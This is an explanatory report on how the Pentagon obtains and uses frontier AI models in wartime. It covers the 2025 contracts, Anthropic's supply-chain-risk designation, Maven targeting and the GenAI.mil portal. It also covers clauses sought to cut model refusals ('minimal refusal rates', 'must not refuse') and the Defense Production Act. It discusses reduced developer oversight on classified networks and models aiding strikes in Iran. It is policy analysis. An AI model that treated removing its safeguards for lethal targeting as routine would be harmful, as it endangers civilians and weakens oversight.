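# Government access to frontier AI in wartime and why AI developers seek state protection

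## What wartime access and state protection mean

Government access to frontier AI in wartime is a state's ability to use frontier models while it is at war. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and private companies own nearly all of them. A single frontier model can draft a report, write software, translate an intercepted message or condense a thousand pages of intelligence. Developers are the companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Wartime means a period of active military hostilities, whether or not anyone has declared war. State protection is any benefit or shelter that a government gives a developer, from money to an assurance that officials will leave it alone.

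Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon signed contracts with all four developers in July 2025 and blacklisted one of them, Anthropic, in March 2026.

### Why armed forces buy frontier models

A developer trains a model by using many thousands of specialised chips to process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run and alter it.

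Few organisations can pay for training at the frontier. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a single computer that would cost $100 billion, and that several other firms were considering $4 billion clusters of chips. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts had a ceiling of $200 million each, one five-hundredth of the price of that computer.

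Still, cost can't be the whole explanation, because governments have paid for very expensive things before. Generous and his co-authors work at or with Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. They attribute the government's difficulty in using the most powerful models mainly to a lack of computing infrastructure and of an agile policy and procurement process. Procurement may be the harder problem to fix. One of their examples is the Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. Frontier models, by contrast, become outdated within months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that the industry's leader changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads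 off Anthropic by October*). A state-built model that went through ordinary military procurement would probably be obsolete by the time it was delivered.

The Pentagon therefore buys AI from private companies, which its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), calls a "commercial-first approach". In the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, and told officials to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Buying AI makes the Pentagon dependent on its suppliers. Michael conceded that relying on one company's model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals.

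### Five levels of access

Access ranges from ordinary use of a model under contract to holding or changing its weights. These levels of access differ in how much a government can do without asking the developer.

At the lowest level of access, the government uses a model under the developer's usage policy, the rules on what customers may use its models for. Officials need no permission for tasks the policy allows, but they need new terms for anything else. The developer also keeps some technical control because it trains the model to refuse some requests and supplies the updates. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024. The two sides later disagreed over whether the existing policy permitted certain military uses, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an order from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.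 At this level, the developer has a strong claim to be the one who interprets the policy.

An any-lawful-use term removes that claim. It lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose, even if the usage policy prohibits it. In a January memo, Hegseth ordered such language added to every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. How much the term permits depends on what the law forbids. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator and a critic of the policy, pointed out that no law bars the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that it regularly acquires vast commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. However, the term only grants permission and doesn't change the model's behavior, so a model whose training makes it likely to refuse a lawful request remains likely to refuse it.

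The government needs a version tuned for its own work, in which the developer loosens the refusals built into the public product. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when someone asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought "Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and both parties say the final contract lacks it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted the confirmation. The document is therefore decent evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what it got. Some government versions certainly exist. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports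 the arrival of two more models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. A tuned version lets officials carry out tasks that the public model would refuse, but they still depend on the developer to make it and its successor.

Priority over other customers lets a government have its orders served first without bargaining, which matters because frontier models run on scarce chips. The United States usually secures priority through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and finance private production for national defense. President Trump invoked it for munitions during the 2026 war with Iran, as reported in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Priority does not by itself expand the list of permitted uses, so a developer's usage policy could still prohibit some of what a government wants to do.

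Possession of the weights gives a government the most freedom. It can run the model on its own machines, retrain it, remove the refusals and keep using it after the developer ends its involvement. The only remaining limits are legal. A government has less control when a model is merely installed on a classified network, because the developer may still control what the next update contains. The D.C. Circuit ordered both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. A government can also get weights without a dispute if a developer publishes them. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, is a startup that DW described as making powerful open-source AI, although Warren noted in July that the company had yet to release a model.

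A government that seized a developer's weights would get only the current model, which would eventually become outdated. Hegseth's memo ruled out working from models that are "months or years old", so the government would still need the developer's cooperation, or its staff, to get newer ones.

### Forms of state protection

The most familiar form of state protection is money, including purchases, loans and grants. A developer may qualify without making anything like a weapon. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning a wartime mobilisation law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

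A state can also help protect a developer's data centres and model weights from spies, thieves and saboteurs by providing guards, counter-intelligence and warnings.

Favourable rules might mean lighter regulation, a role in drafting it, or preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The federal government was both customer and rule-maker when Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while large technology firms pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

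Legal immunity stops injured people from suing a company, or from winning. An indemnity gives the company much the same protection through another party's promise to pay its legal losses. Outside AI, a federal law already shields companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats, which is useful for national security. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend that shield to 2035 through the defense authorization bill.

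State protection can also mean safety from the government's own penalties, such as a supply chain risk designation. This formal finding lets a US agency exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for the agency. Anthropic, which received such a designation, argues that the courts have left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

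It seems a stretch to call relief from government penalties protection, because the threat and the relief come from the same government. Money, security, favourable rules and immunity, by contrast, help a developer against rivals, thieves, plaintiffs and state legislatures. One test is whether the developer ends up better off than if officials had done nothing. A developer with a new contract or a guarded data centre does, while one that gives way to escape a designation only keeps what it already had.

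The test is harder to apply when a company depends on federal purchases. Any buyer may ordinarily stop buying, but a cancelled order may hurt such a company as much as a fine. A designation goes further than a lost sale because it also affects the supplier's dealings with other contractors. The difference matters when interpreting a developer's behaviour, since two companies might sign identical terms, one because it wanted the business and the other because it feared the consequences of refusing.

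### The exchange and the July 2025 contracts

The government wants access to frontier AI, developers want state protection, and each can provide what the other wants. The exchange doesn't have to be written down. The Department of War has come fairly close to stating its side in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of May 1, 2026, which ties American leadership in AI to developers that allow the "full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions.

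On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with limited supervision. Each contract was capped at $200 million, a figure that gives little indication of what the Pentagon actually paid. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon had not specified which missions the work would support.

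The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of records released through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. It describes a relationship that went beyond an ordinary software sale. The developers agreed to provide their best language models, advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and take part in simulated crises with officials. In return they could receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. A later amendment provided for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands.

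Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. That seems right, and it suggests that the $200 million ceiling understates what the developers gained, since a supplier that helps shape its customer's strategy gains influence as well as revenue. But The Intercept reported no clause promising a developer immunity, lighter regulation or safety from penalties. Given the redactions, the absence of such a clause is weak evidence either way. The contracts document access, money and shared information, and any protection beyond that is inferred from how the parties behaved.

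### What war changes

War adds urgency, and Hegseth's memo let officials claim that urgency without a war by telling them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It also told them to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what a model does and what people intend it to do), and it set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. A developer needs time to negotiate usage terms, and under orders like these its caution starts to look like obstruction.

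Secrecy makes the bargain harder to check. Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about its classified-network agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". The Intercept found that officials had blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amended contract. Developers may not know how their models are used either. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A usage policy is much less useful to a developer that cannot see how the customer uses the model.

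Finally, judges are reluctant to overrule the executive on national security, especially during wartime. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case went on. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer irreparable harm, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The delay mattered in practice, since by Michael's estimate the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models before the court ruled.

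Courts do not always defer to the government. In August, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, contrasts that ruling with the D.C. Circuit's later decision for the Pentagon under a different law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full appeals court to reconsider the later decision. Still, a developer that expects to lose in court, or to win too late, has more reason to seek the government's favour beforehand.

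### Timeline, July 2025 to December 2026

Many of the 2026 dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Bot Mutiny's summary of the September opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announces contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
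- December 2025: Hegseth announces GenAI.mil.
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders any-lawful-use terms into Pentagon AI contracts.
- February 2026: xAI agrees to the use of its model Grok in classified systems.
- February 24, 2026: Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept an any-lawful-use term.
- February 26, 2026: Anthropic refuses.
- February 27, 2026: Hegseth publicly directs the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
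- February 27, 2026: OpenAI signs terms for classified networks.
- March 3, 2026: Hegseth makes the formal determination against Anthropic.
- March 6, 2026: The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues in Washington and in California.
- April 8, 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation.
- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies.
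- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which return on July 1.
- August 27, 2026: The California judge rules against the Pentagon.
- August 31, 2026: Grok and ChatGPT join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
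- December 11, 2026: The stopgap extension of the cyber threat-sharing shield runs out unless Congress acts.

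## How frontier models reach the armed forces

An intelligence analyst who uses a frontier model on a classified network may never deal with the company that trained it. The developer signs a contract, a cloud company hosts the model, security officials approve the system, and often another company builds the software on the analyst's screen. Each of them gets some ability to see, change or stop the armed forces' use of the model. The developer starts with most of that control but loses much of it by the time the model reaches the analyst.

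### From the contract to the classified network

The contract settles many later questions about control before anyone uses the model. Under the July 2025 agreements, the four developers were to build prototypes and keep refining them for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists existing Pentagon platforms that would run the models, including the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for intelligence and targeting. Either side can still stop a deployment at this stage by refusing to sign. Anthropic refused in February 2026, rejecting the any-lawful-use term, and the Pentagon began replacing its models on classified systems.

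A developer can also supply the armed forces through another company. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data integration company, in late 2024 to provide Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through Amazon's cloud service, AWS. This was more than half a year before Anthropic had its own Pentagon contract. Such an arrangement adds other companies' terms between the developer and the user, and the developer's usage policy applies to the user only if those companies pass it on.

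The cloud company runs the machines that hold the weights. With an ordinary business customer, the developer or the cloud company can usually log requests, search the logs for misuse and close the account if the customer breaks the rules. The developer can also replace the model with a new version at any time. On servers reserved for the government, the cloud company still controls the hardware and could in principle shut it down, but officials have much more say over who reads the logs and when the software changes.

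Before anyone uses the system for real work, a Pentagon official must sign an authorisation to operate, which formally accepts the system's security risks. The official considers issues such as where the data is stored and who can access it, and can sign without judging whether the model gives good answers. If the official refuses or withdraws authorisation, the deployment stops, even if commanders want it. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to speed up the process through reciprocity, in which one part of the Department of War accepts another's existing approval.

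Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so a developer can't serve them from its usual data centres, and someone has to install a copy of the model inside. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, notes that Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, while the classified networks offer very few. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get its models onto them. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, complained that integrating with the protections around these systems takes so much work that he couldn't simply turn on a few alternatives. By June 2026, three frontier models were fit for both Secret and Top Secret networks, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in the Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion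 for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026).

Once a copy of a model is on a classified network, the developer can no longer monitor its use as it normally would. Requests and answers stay on the network, where employees without a security clearance can't read them, and the automated checks that look for misuse on the public service can't send results back to the developer. The developer learns only what officials choose to share and what its own cleared staff happen to see.

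### Maven and the analyst's screen

Project Maven began in 2017, when American forces were collecting far more drone footage than their analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main contractor, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. The resulting software, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources.

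CSIS has pieced together how a user can carry out a strike with the software. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, finds a possible target in a drone or satellite feed and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the target and compares the time to strike, distance and fuel of the weapons available nearby, then orders the strike and watches its effects through the same feeds. None of these steps requires a frontier language model, which is easy to miss in news reports about "AI targeting".

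Analysts use the language model through a separate Palantir layer called AIP. They can type questions about the battlefield in ordinary English, upload documents for the model to analyze, or build assistants with access to particular files and tools. The model can also read thousands of detections from the computer-vision systems, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. These suggestions probably matter more than the convenience of typing in English, because they affect which possibilities a commander considers.

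It is hard to establish how much the language model adds. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but this is one person's estimate. A better-documented comparison comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Palantir announced its plan to put Claude on classified networks only in November 2024, so most of that improvement must have come from other parts of the system.

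The developer is fairly remote at this last step. The user and the chain of command can see what the model produces. Palantir, which has advertised its software as "model-agnostic", can change the model's tools and data or replace the model. The Pentagon can stop any of this. Michael told Vincent in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, and that users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster. He was defending a decision he had helped make, so his account of users' preferences deserves some caution. The move still suggests that a determined customer can replace a model inside Maven within months.

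Replacing Palantir would be harder than replacing a model developer. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Palantir's Maven system become a program of record, an approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The department then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 fiscal year. The Pentagon can rely less on any one developer while relying more on Palantir, which connects the developers' models to the Pentagon's data.

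### GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal

Most Pentagon staff encounter frontier models through GenAI.mil, a web portal open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok added in August 2026 had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest security authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. Vincent says staff are expected to use OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling out travel forms.

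Users here see something close to the developer's commercial chatbot, with chat, files and reusable assistants, without a Palantir layer in between. Developers therefore influence the daily experience more than they do inside Maven, but the Pentagon still decides who may log in, which models are available and when one is removed. Plans to add Claude ended with the contract dispute.

Formal access through the portal can also differ a lot from useful access. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil: other software could not call the models, the portal could not work inside an email inbox, and this person could not build agents. Service members in Hawaii were teaching sailors to build AI agents in July, so the restrictions may vary.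 Hegseth's January memo had promised GenAI.mil at all classification levels, but the August additions covered only unclassified work.

### Refusals, updates and ageing copies

A usage policy is a customer's promise about how it will use a model, and a developer that can't see that use will struggle to enforce it. A trained refusal, by contrast, is part of the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs. A model that declines to rank drone strike targets when used over the public internet will tend to decline inside a sealed military network too, where its developer can't see the request. A filter that runs as separate software might not be installed there. The Pentagon therefore has a practical reason to care about refusals even after it has secured the contract terms it wants.

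Frontier models usually reach the armed forces as government-tuned versions, a label that covers quite different products. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as offering a "familiar commercial experience". In the June declaration, as quoted by Common Dreams, Stanley used the name Grok Gov Model for the "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products that the military relies on. Stanley also said the model has features that no other frontier model has, but the government's brief does not list them. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions whether, or how much, the developers changed what the models refuse to do.

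Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without any formal authority. It can build restrictions into a model, alter the model through updates, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold information that would explain a strange answer. They add that officers may slowly adapt their habits to what the product does well. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it helps explain why officials were uneasy about a restriction that might rarely have affected a mission. The remedies they discuss include the right to keep a version unchanged, known as pinning, and the right to return to an earlier version if an update goes badly.

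A pinned model becomes outdated. Its training data ends at a fixed date, so a model trained before a war contains no information about that war. Users can supply recent documents, and Maven has tools for this, but new documents don't make the model better at reasoning or writing software. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights escapes the vendor's policies, but concedes that models go stale and are expensive to retrain. Both points seem right. A closed copy protects the government if the developer wants to change or remove the current model, but not if the developer declines to supply the next one.

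This is worse for the Pentagon because Hegseth made a 30-day deadline for new models a primary criterion for buying them. In June, Stanley told a court that the military would be less able to meet its mission and keep pace with adversaries if xAI could not keep upgrading Grok, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The government was asking the court to dismiss a pollution case against xAI's power supply, so it had a strong reason to stress how much it needed the company. The basic claim is still plausible, since Hegseth had said much the same about old models five months earlier, when no lawsuit was at stake.

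### What the contract records show

The records that The Intercept published in September 2026 are the best public evidence on these arrangements, but they cover the suppliers unevenly. They include only one contract for deployment on classified networks, OpenAI's, dated February 27. The government had not yet handed over the equivalent documents for the other suppliers. OpenAI's amended contract has a blacked-out "System Oversight" section, which has no counterpart in the released xAI and Google papers. Those companies' classified terms may well be in the papers that are still missing, so the difference does not show that they agreed to less oversight.

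Under that contract, OpenAI may place engineers inside the military to help government staff install and use the system. These engineers can see some of the activity that a closed network hides from the developer. But an engineer with a clearance may learn exactly how a command uses the model and still have no right to tell colleagues who lack one, including most of those who write the usage policy. Embedded engineers also help the customer get more out of the product, which is a different job from checking on the customer. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in war, thinks the extent of the collaboration casts doubt on the limits the developers claim to have set.

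A document labelled P00003, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, includes the phrase "minimal refusal rates." A refusal rate is the share of requests a model turns down. Some refusals are mistakes, such as declining to translate an intercepted threat because it is violent, and any military customer would want fewer of those. But the overall rate also includes well-judged refusals, so a supplier under pressure to lower it would have reason to remove both kinds.

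Whether OpenAI ever accepted the phrase is still in dispute. OpenAI denies it and calls the document an early draft. But The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, none of the released papers carried a draft label, and a separate paper signed by both parties on February 6 records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, later stated that the wording appears in no current contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低* (2026). His statement doesn't rule out an earlier version that contained it. OpenAI's broader denial would fit the February 6 signature if the two sides had cut the phrase before signing and the government then released the wrong file. That would be an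 ordinary mistake, but the published papers can't confirm it.

### The any-lawful-use directive and the civilian clause

Hegseth justified the any-lawful-use term in the January memo by writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His deadline for adding the term to contracts was July 8. According to a law-firm note on LexBlog, the Pentagon had not yet released the wording.

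The wording matters because the public statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If the government may use the model for anything lawful, that list should be either redundant or contradictory. The list may mostly restate limits that the parties believe the law already imposes, or the Pentagon may have made exceptions. A reader would need the full contract to know.

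In June, President Trump issued a national security memorandum directing agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with his AI policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

Meanwhile the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, was drafting a rule that went further than Hegseth's. The first version, published on March 6, would have required contractors to grant an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems for any lawful government purpose during the contract. The systems also "must not refuse" to produce outputs on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to the draft text quoted in Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure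 and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The draft would have applied to the filters and guardrails that operate when a model answers, which an any-lawful-use term does not affect. Because the licence was irrevocable, a developer that objected to how an agency was using its model could not have withdrawn it before the contract ended.

Two other provisions would have shifted control. Under the March draft, the government would own any model fine-tuned for it, as Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* explains, although legal ownership alone would not put the model's weights on a government machine. The clause would also override conflicting commercial terms and make contractors responsible for their suppliers. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to vouch for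 a large AI provider whose standard online terms it could not negotiate.

By June 17, GSA had pulled back from the sweeping licence and was seeking comments on a revised clause that protects trade secrets and gives contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal at that date and not binding. The irrevocable licence is therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted in March, but agencies do not hold it as a right.

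### Reported uses in Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Press reports the following month linked Claude to the operation, and CSIS relays that the military used it through a Palantir system that the reports did not name. What Claude did is unknown. It could have helped plan the raid or only summarised documents.

More is public about Iran, where the war began in late February. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command was using Claude in the bombardment despite Hegseth's ban, including for "target identification". The Pentagon had allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, which partly reconciles the continued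 use with the ban. Claude therefore remained in use inside a military system after the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic had collapsed.

The clearest official statement concerns a different model, Grok. In the June declaration, Stanley described strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Justice Department lawyers credited this to Grok, working through Maven, but eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that Stanley credited Maven for the strikes and Grok for greater "operational efficiency". The distinction matters because much of Maven works without any language model. eWeek adds that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself.

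Stanley's account is also hard to reconcile with Michael's. Michael has said repeatedly that the Pentagon relied on a single AI vendor before the dispute, and that adding others to classified systems was slow. xAI agreed to classified use of Grok only in February, the month the war began. The government's brief does not date the 96 hours in Stanley's account. If they were the first 96 hours of the war, either Grok was ready remarkably fast or it did little of the work. If they came later, the two accounts are consistent.

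The American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Nobody has publicly established whether a frontier model helped choose the target. Maven was in heavy use that day, and the reports about Claude make its involvement possible, but not likely for any particular strike among a thousand. An error could equally have come from computer vision, an old database or a person. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he didn't know, which is believable because a developer can see little on a classified network. Wei and Shu recommend that military systems log the model version, the prompts and every human intervention behind a result. The Pentagon would hold any such records from Maven for February.

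## The legal powers to compel or exclude a developer

When a developer refuses the government's terms, the government can try to force it to supply its model or exclude it from government work. The main American law for compelling supply is the Defense Production Act, and two procurement statutes allow exclusion. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) introduced the Act to general readers for the Associated Press two days after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum in February 2026. President Trump has since said that the Act and other existing laws already let him rein in dangerous AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested these tools against frontier models. Most of the legal argument therefore rests on the wording of the statutes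 and on old cases about steel mills, laundries and law schools.

### Orders, money and information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Section 101, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, gives the president two powers. He may require a company to accept and perform defence contracts ahead of its other work, if he finds the company capable of performing them. He may also allocate, or decide who gets, "materials, services, and facilities" on the conditions he thinks necessary. The priority power does not extend to contracts of employment, so the government can't use it to force engineers to work for it.

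The government also can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market until the president finds that the material is scarce and essential, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to civilian supply. Trump made that finding for medical supplies in March 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats the finding as a condition on every use of these powers, but the statute requires it only for controlling the civilian market. One order for one military customer doesn't control a market, but an order that took most of a developer's computing capacity away from the public might.

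The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods, under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, and authorises other agencies to place "rated" orders for approved programmes. A DO rating puts an order ahead of ordinary commercial ones, and a DX rating puts it ahead of DO orders. A directive from Commerce can override both. The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a developer with a rated order would place rated orders for any chips or cloud capacity it needed to fill that order, and would get them ahead of its rivals.

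Title III of the Act lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, which give a developer a reason to cooperate but no duty to do so. In October 2026 the administration planned to spend up to $150 million of Title III money on oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Purchases and subsidies that total more than $50 million for one industrial shortfall ordinarily need an act of Congress, although Trump waived that requirement during the pandemic. These sums are small next to the cost of frontier training, but the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, and funding on that scale could pay for a lot of the equipment that AI depends on.

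Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the Act, including for studies of the industrial base. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report on the training, on who held the weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

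Critics thought that Biden had stretched section 705, because ongoing safety reports do not obviously help anyone administer a law about defence production. Defenders pointed to the section's words about industrial studies. They had a decent argument, because officials can hardly judge what an industry could supply in a war without knowing what it makes. No court settled the question. Either way, section 705 would help the government learn about a model, and perhaps inspect it on the developer's premises, but not use it.

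Anyone who wilfully disobeys a priority order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, so the more serious threats are prison for an executive and a court injunction, which would make further refusal contempt of court.

### Expiry on December 11, 2026

Congress extended the Act's expiring powers to December 11, 2026, and had not extended them further as of December 5. Temporary renewal is normal for this law. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

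A stopgap spending law set the Act's current expiry date. A draft of the law's extensions, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date from September 30 to December 11. Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Government funding also runs out on December 11. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on November 30 that the White House had suggested another stopgap until March 31, while some Democrats preferred February. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if it included a clause to do so, as the last one did.

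A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, which weakens this limit, but a president would still have to name an emergency and connect the order to it, which the present law doesn't require.

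Some provisions would survive a lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections with no end date, including those on companies' immunity and antitrust defence. Section 705, which contains the power to demand information, isn't among the four, but under its own terms that power continues for two years after the Act ends. A developer that received a demand for records during a lapse could dispute whether the power still applied.

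### A priority order for a forbidden use

Suppose the Pentagon places a DO-rated order for a year's use of a developer's best commercial model on a classified network, and plans to let the model select targets without human approval. The developer sells the model widely, and its usage policy prohibits all customers from letting it select targets this way.

The developer can't refuse the order merely because it dislikes the customer or has promised its capacity to someone else. Suppliers must accept rated orders unless an exception applies. According to a guide for contractors from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a business must accept if it normally sells the item and can meet the delivery terms. The developer meets the first condition because it normally sells the model.

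Under section 700.13 of Commerce's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided that the supplier doesn't discriminate among customers. This exception might help an AI developer, depending mainly on whether its usage policy counts as a term of sale.

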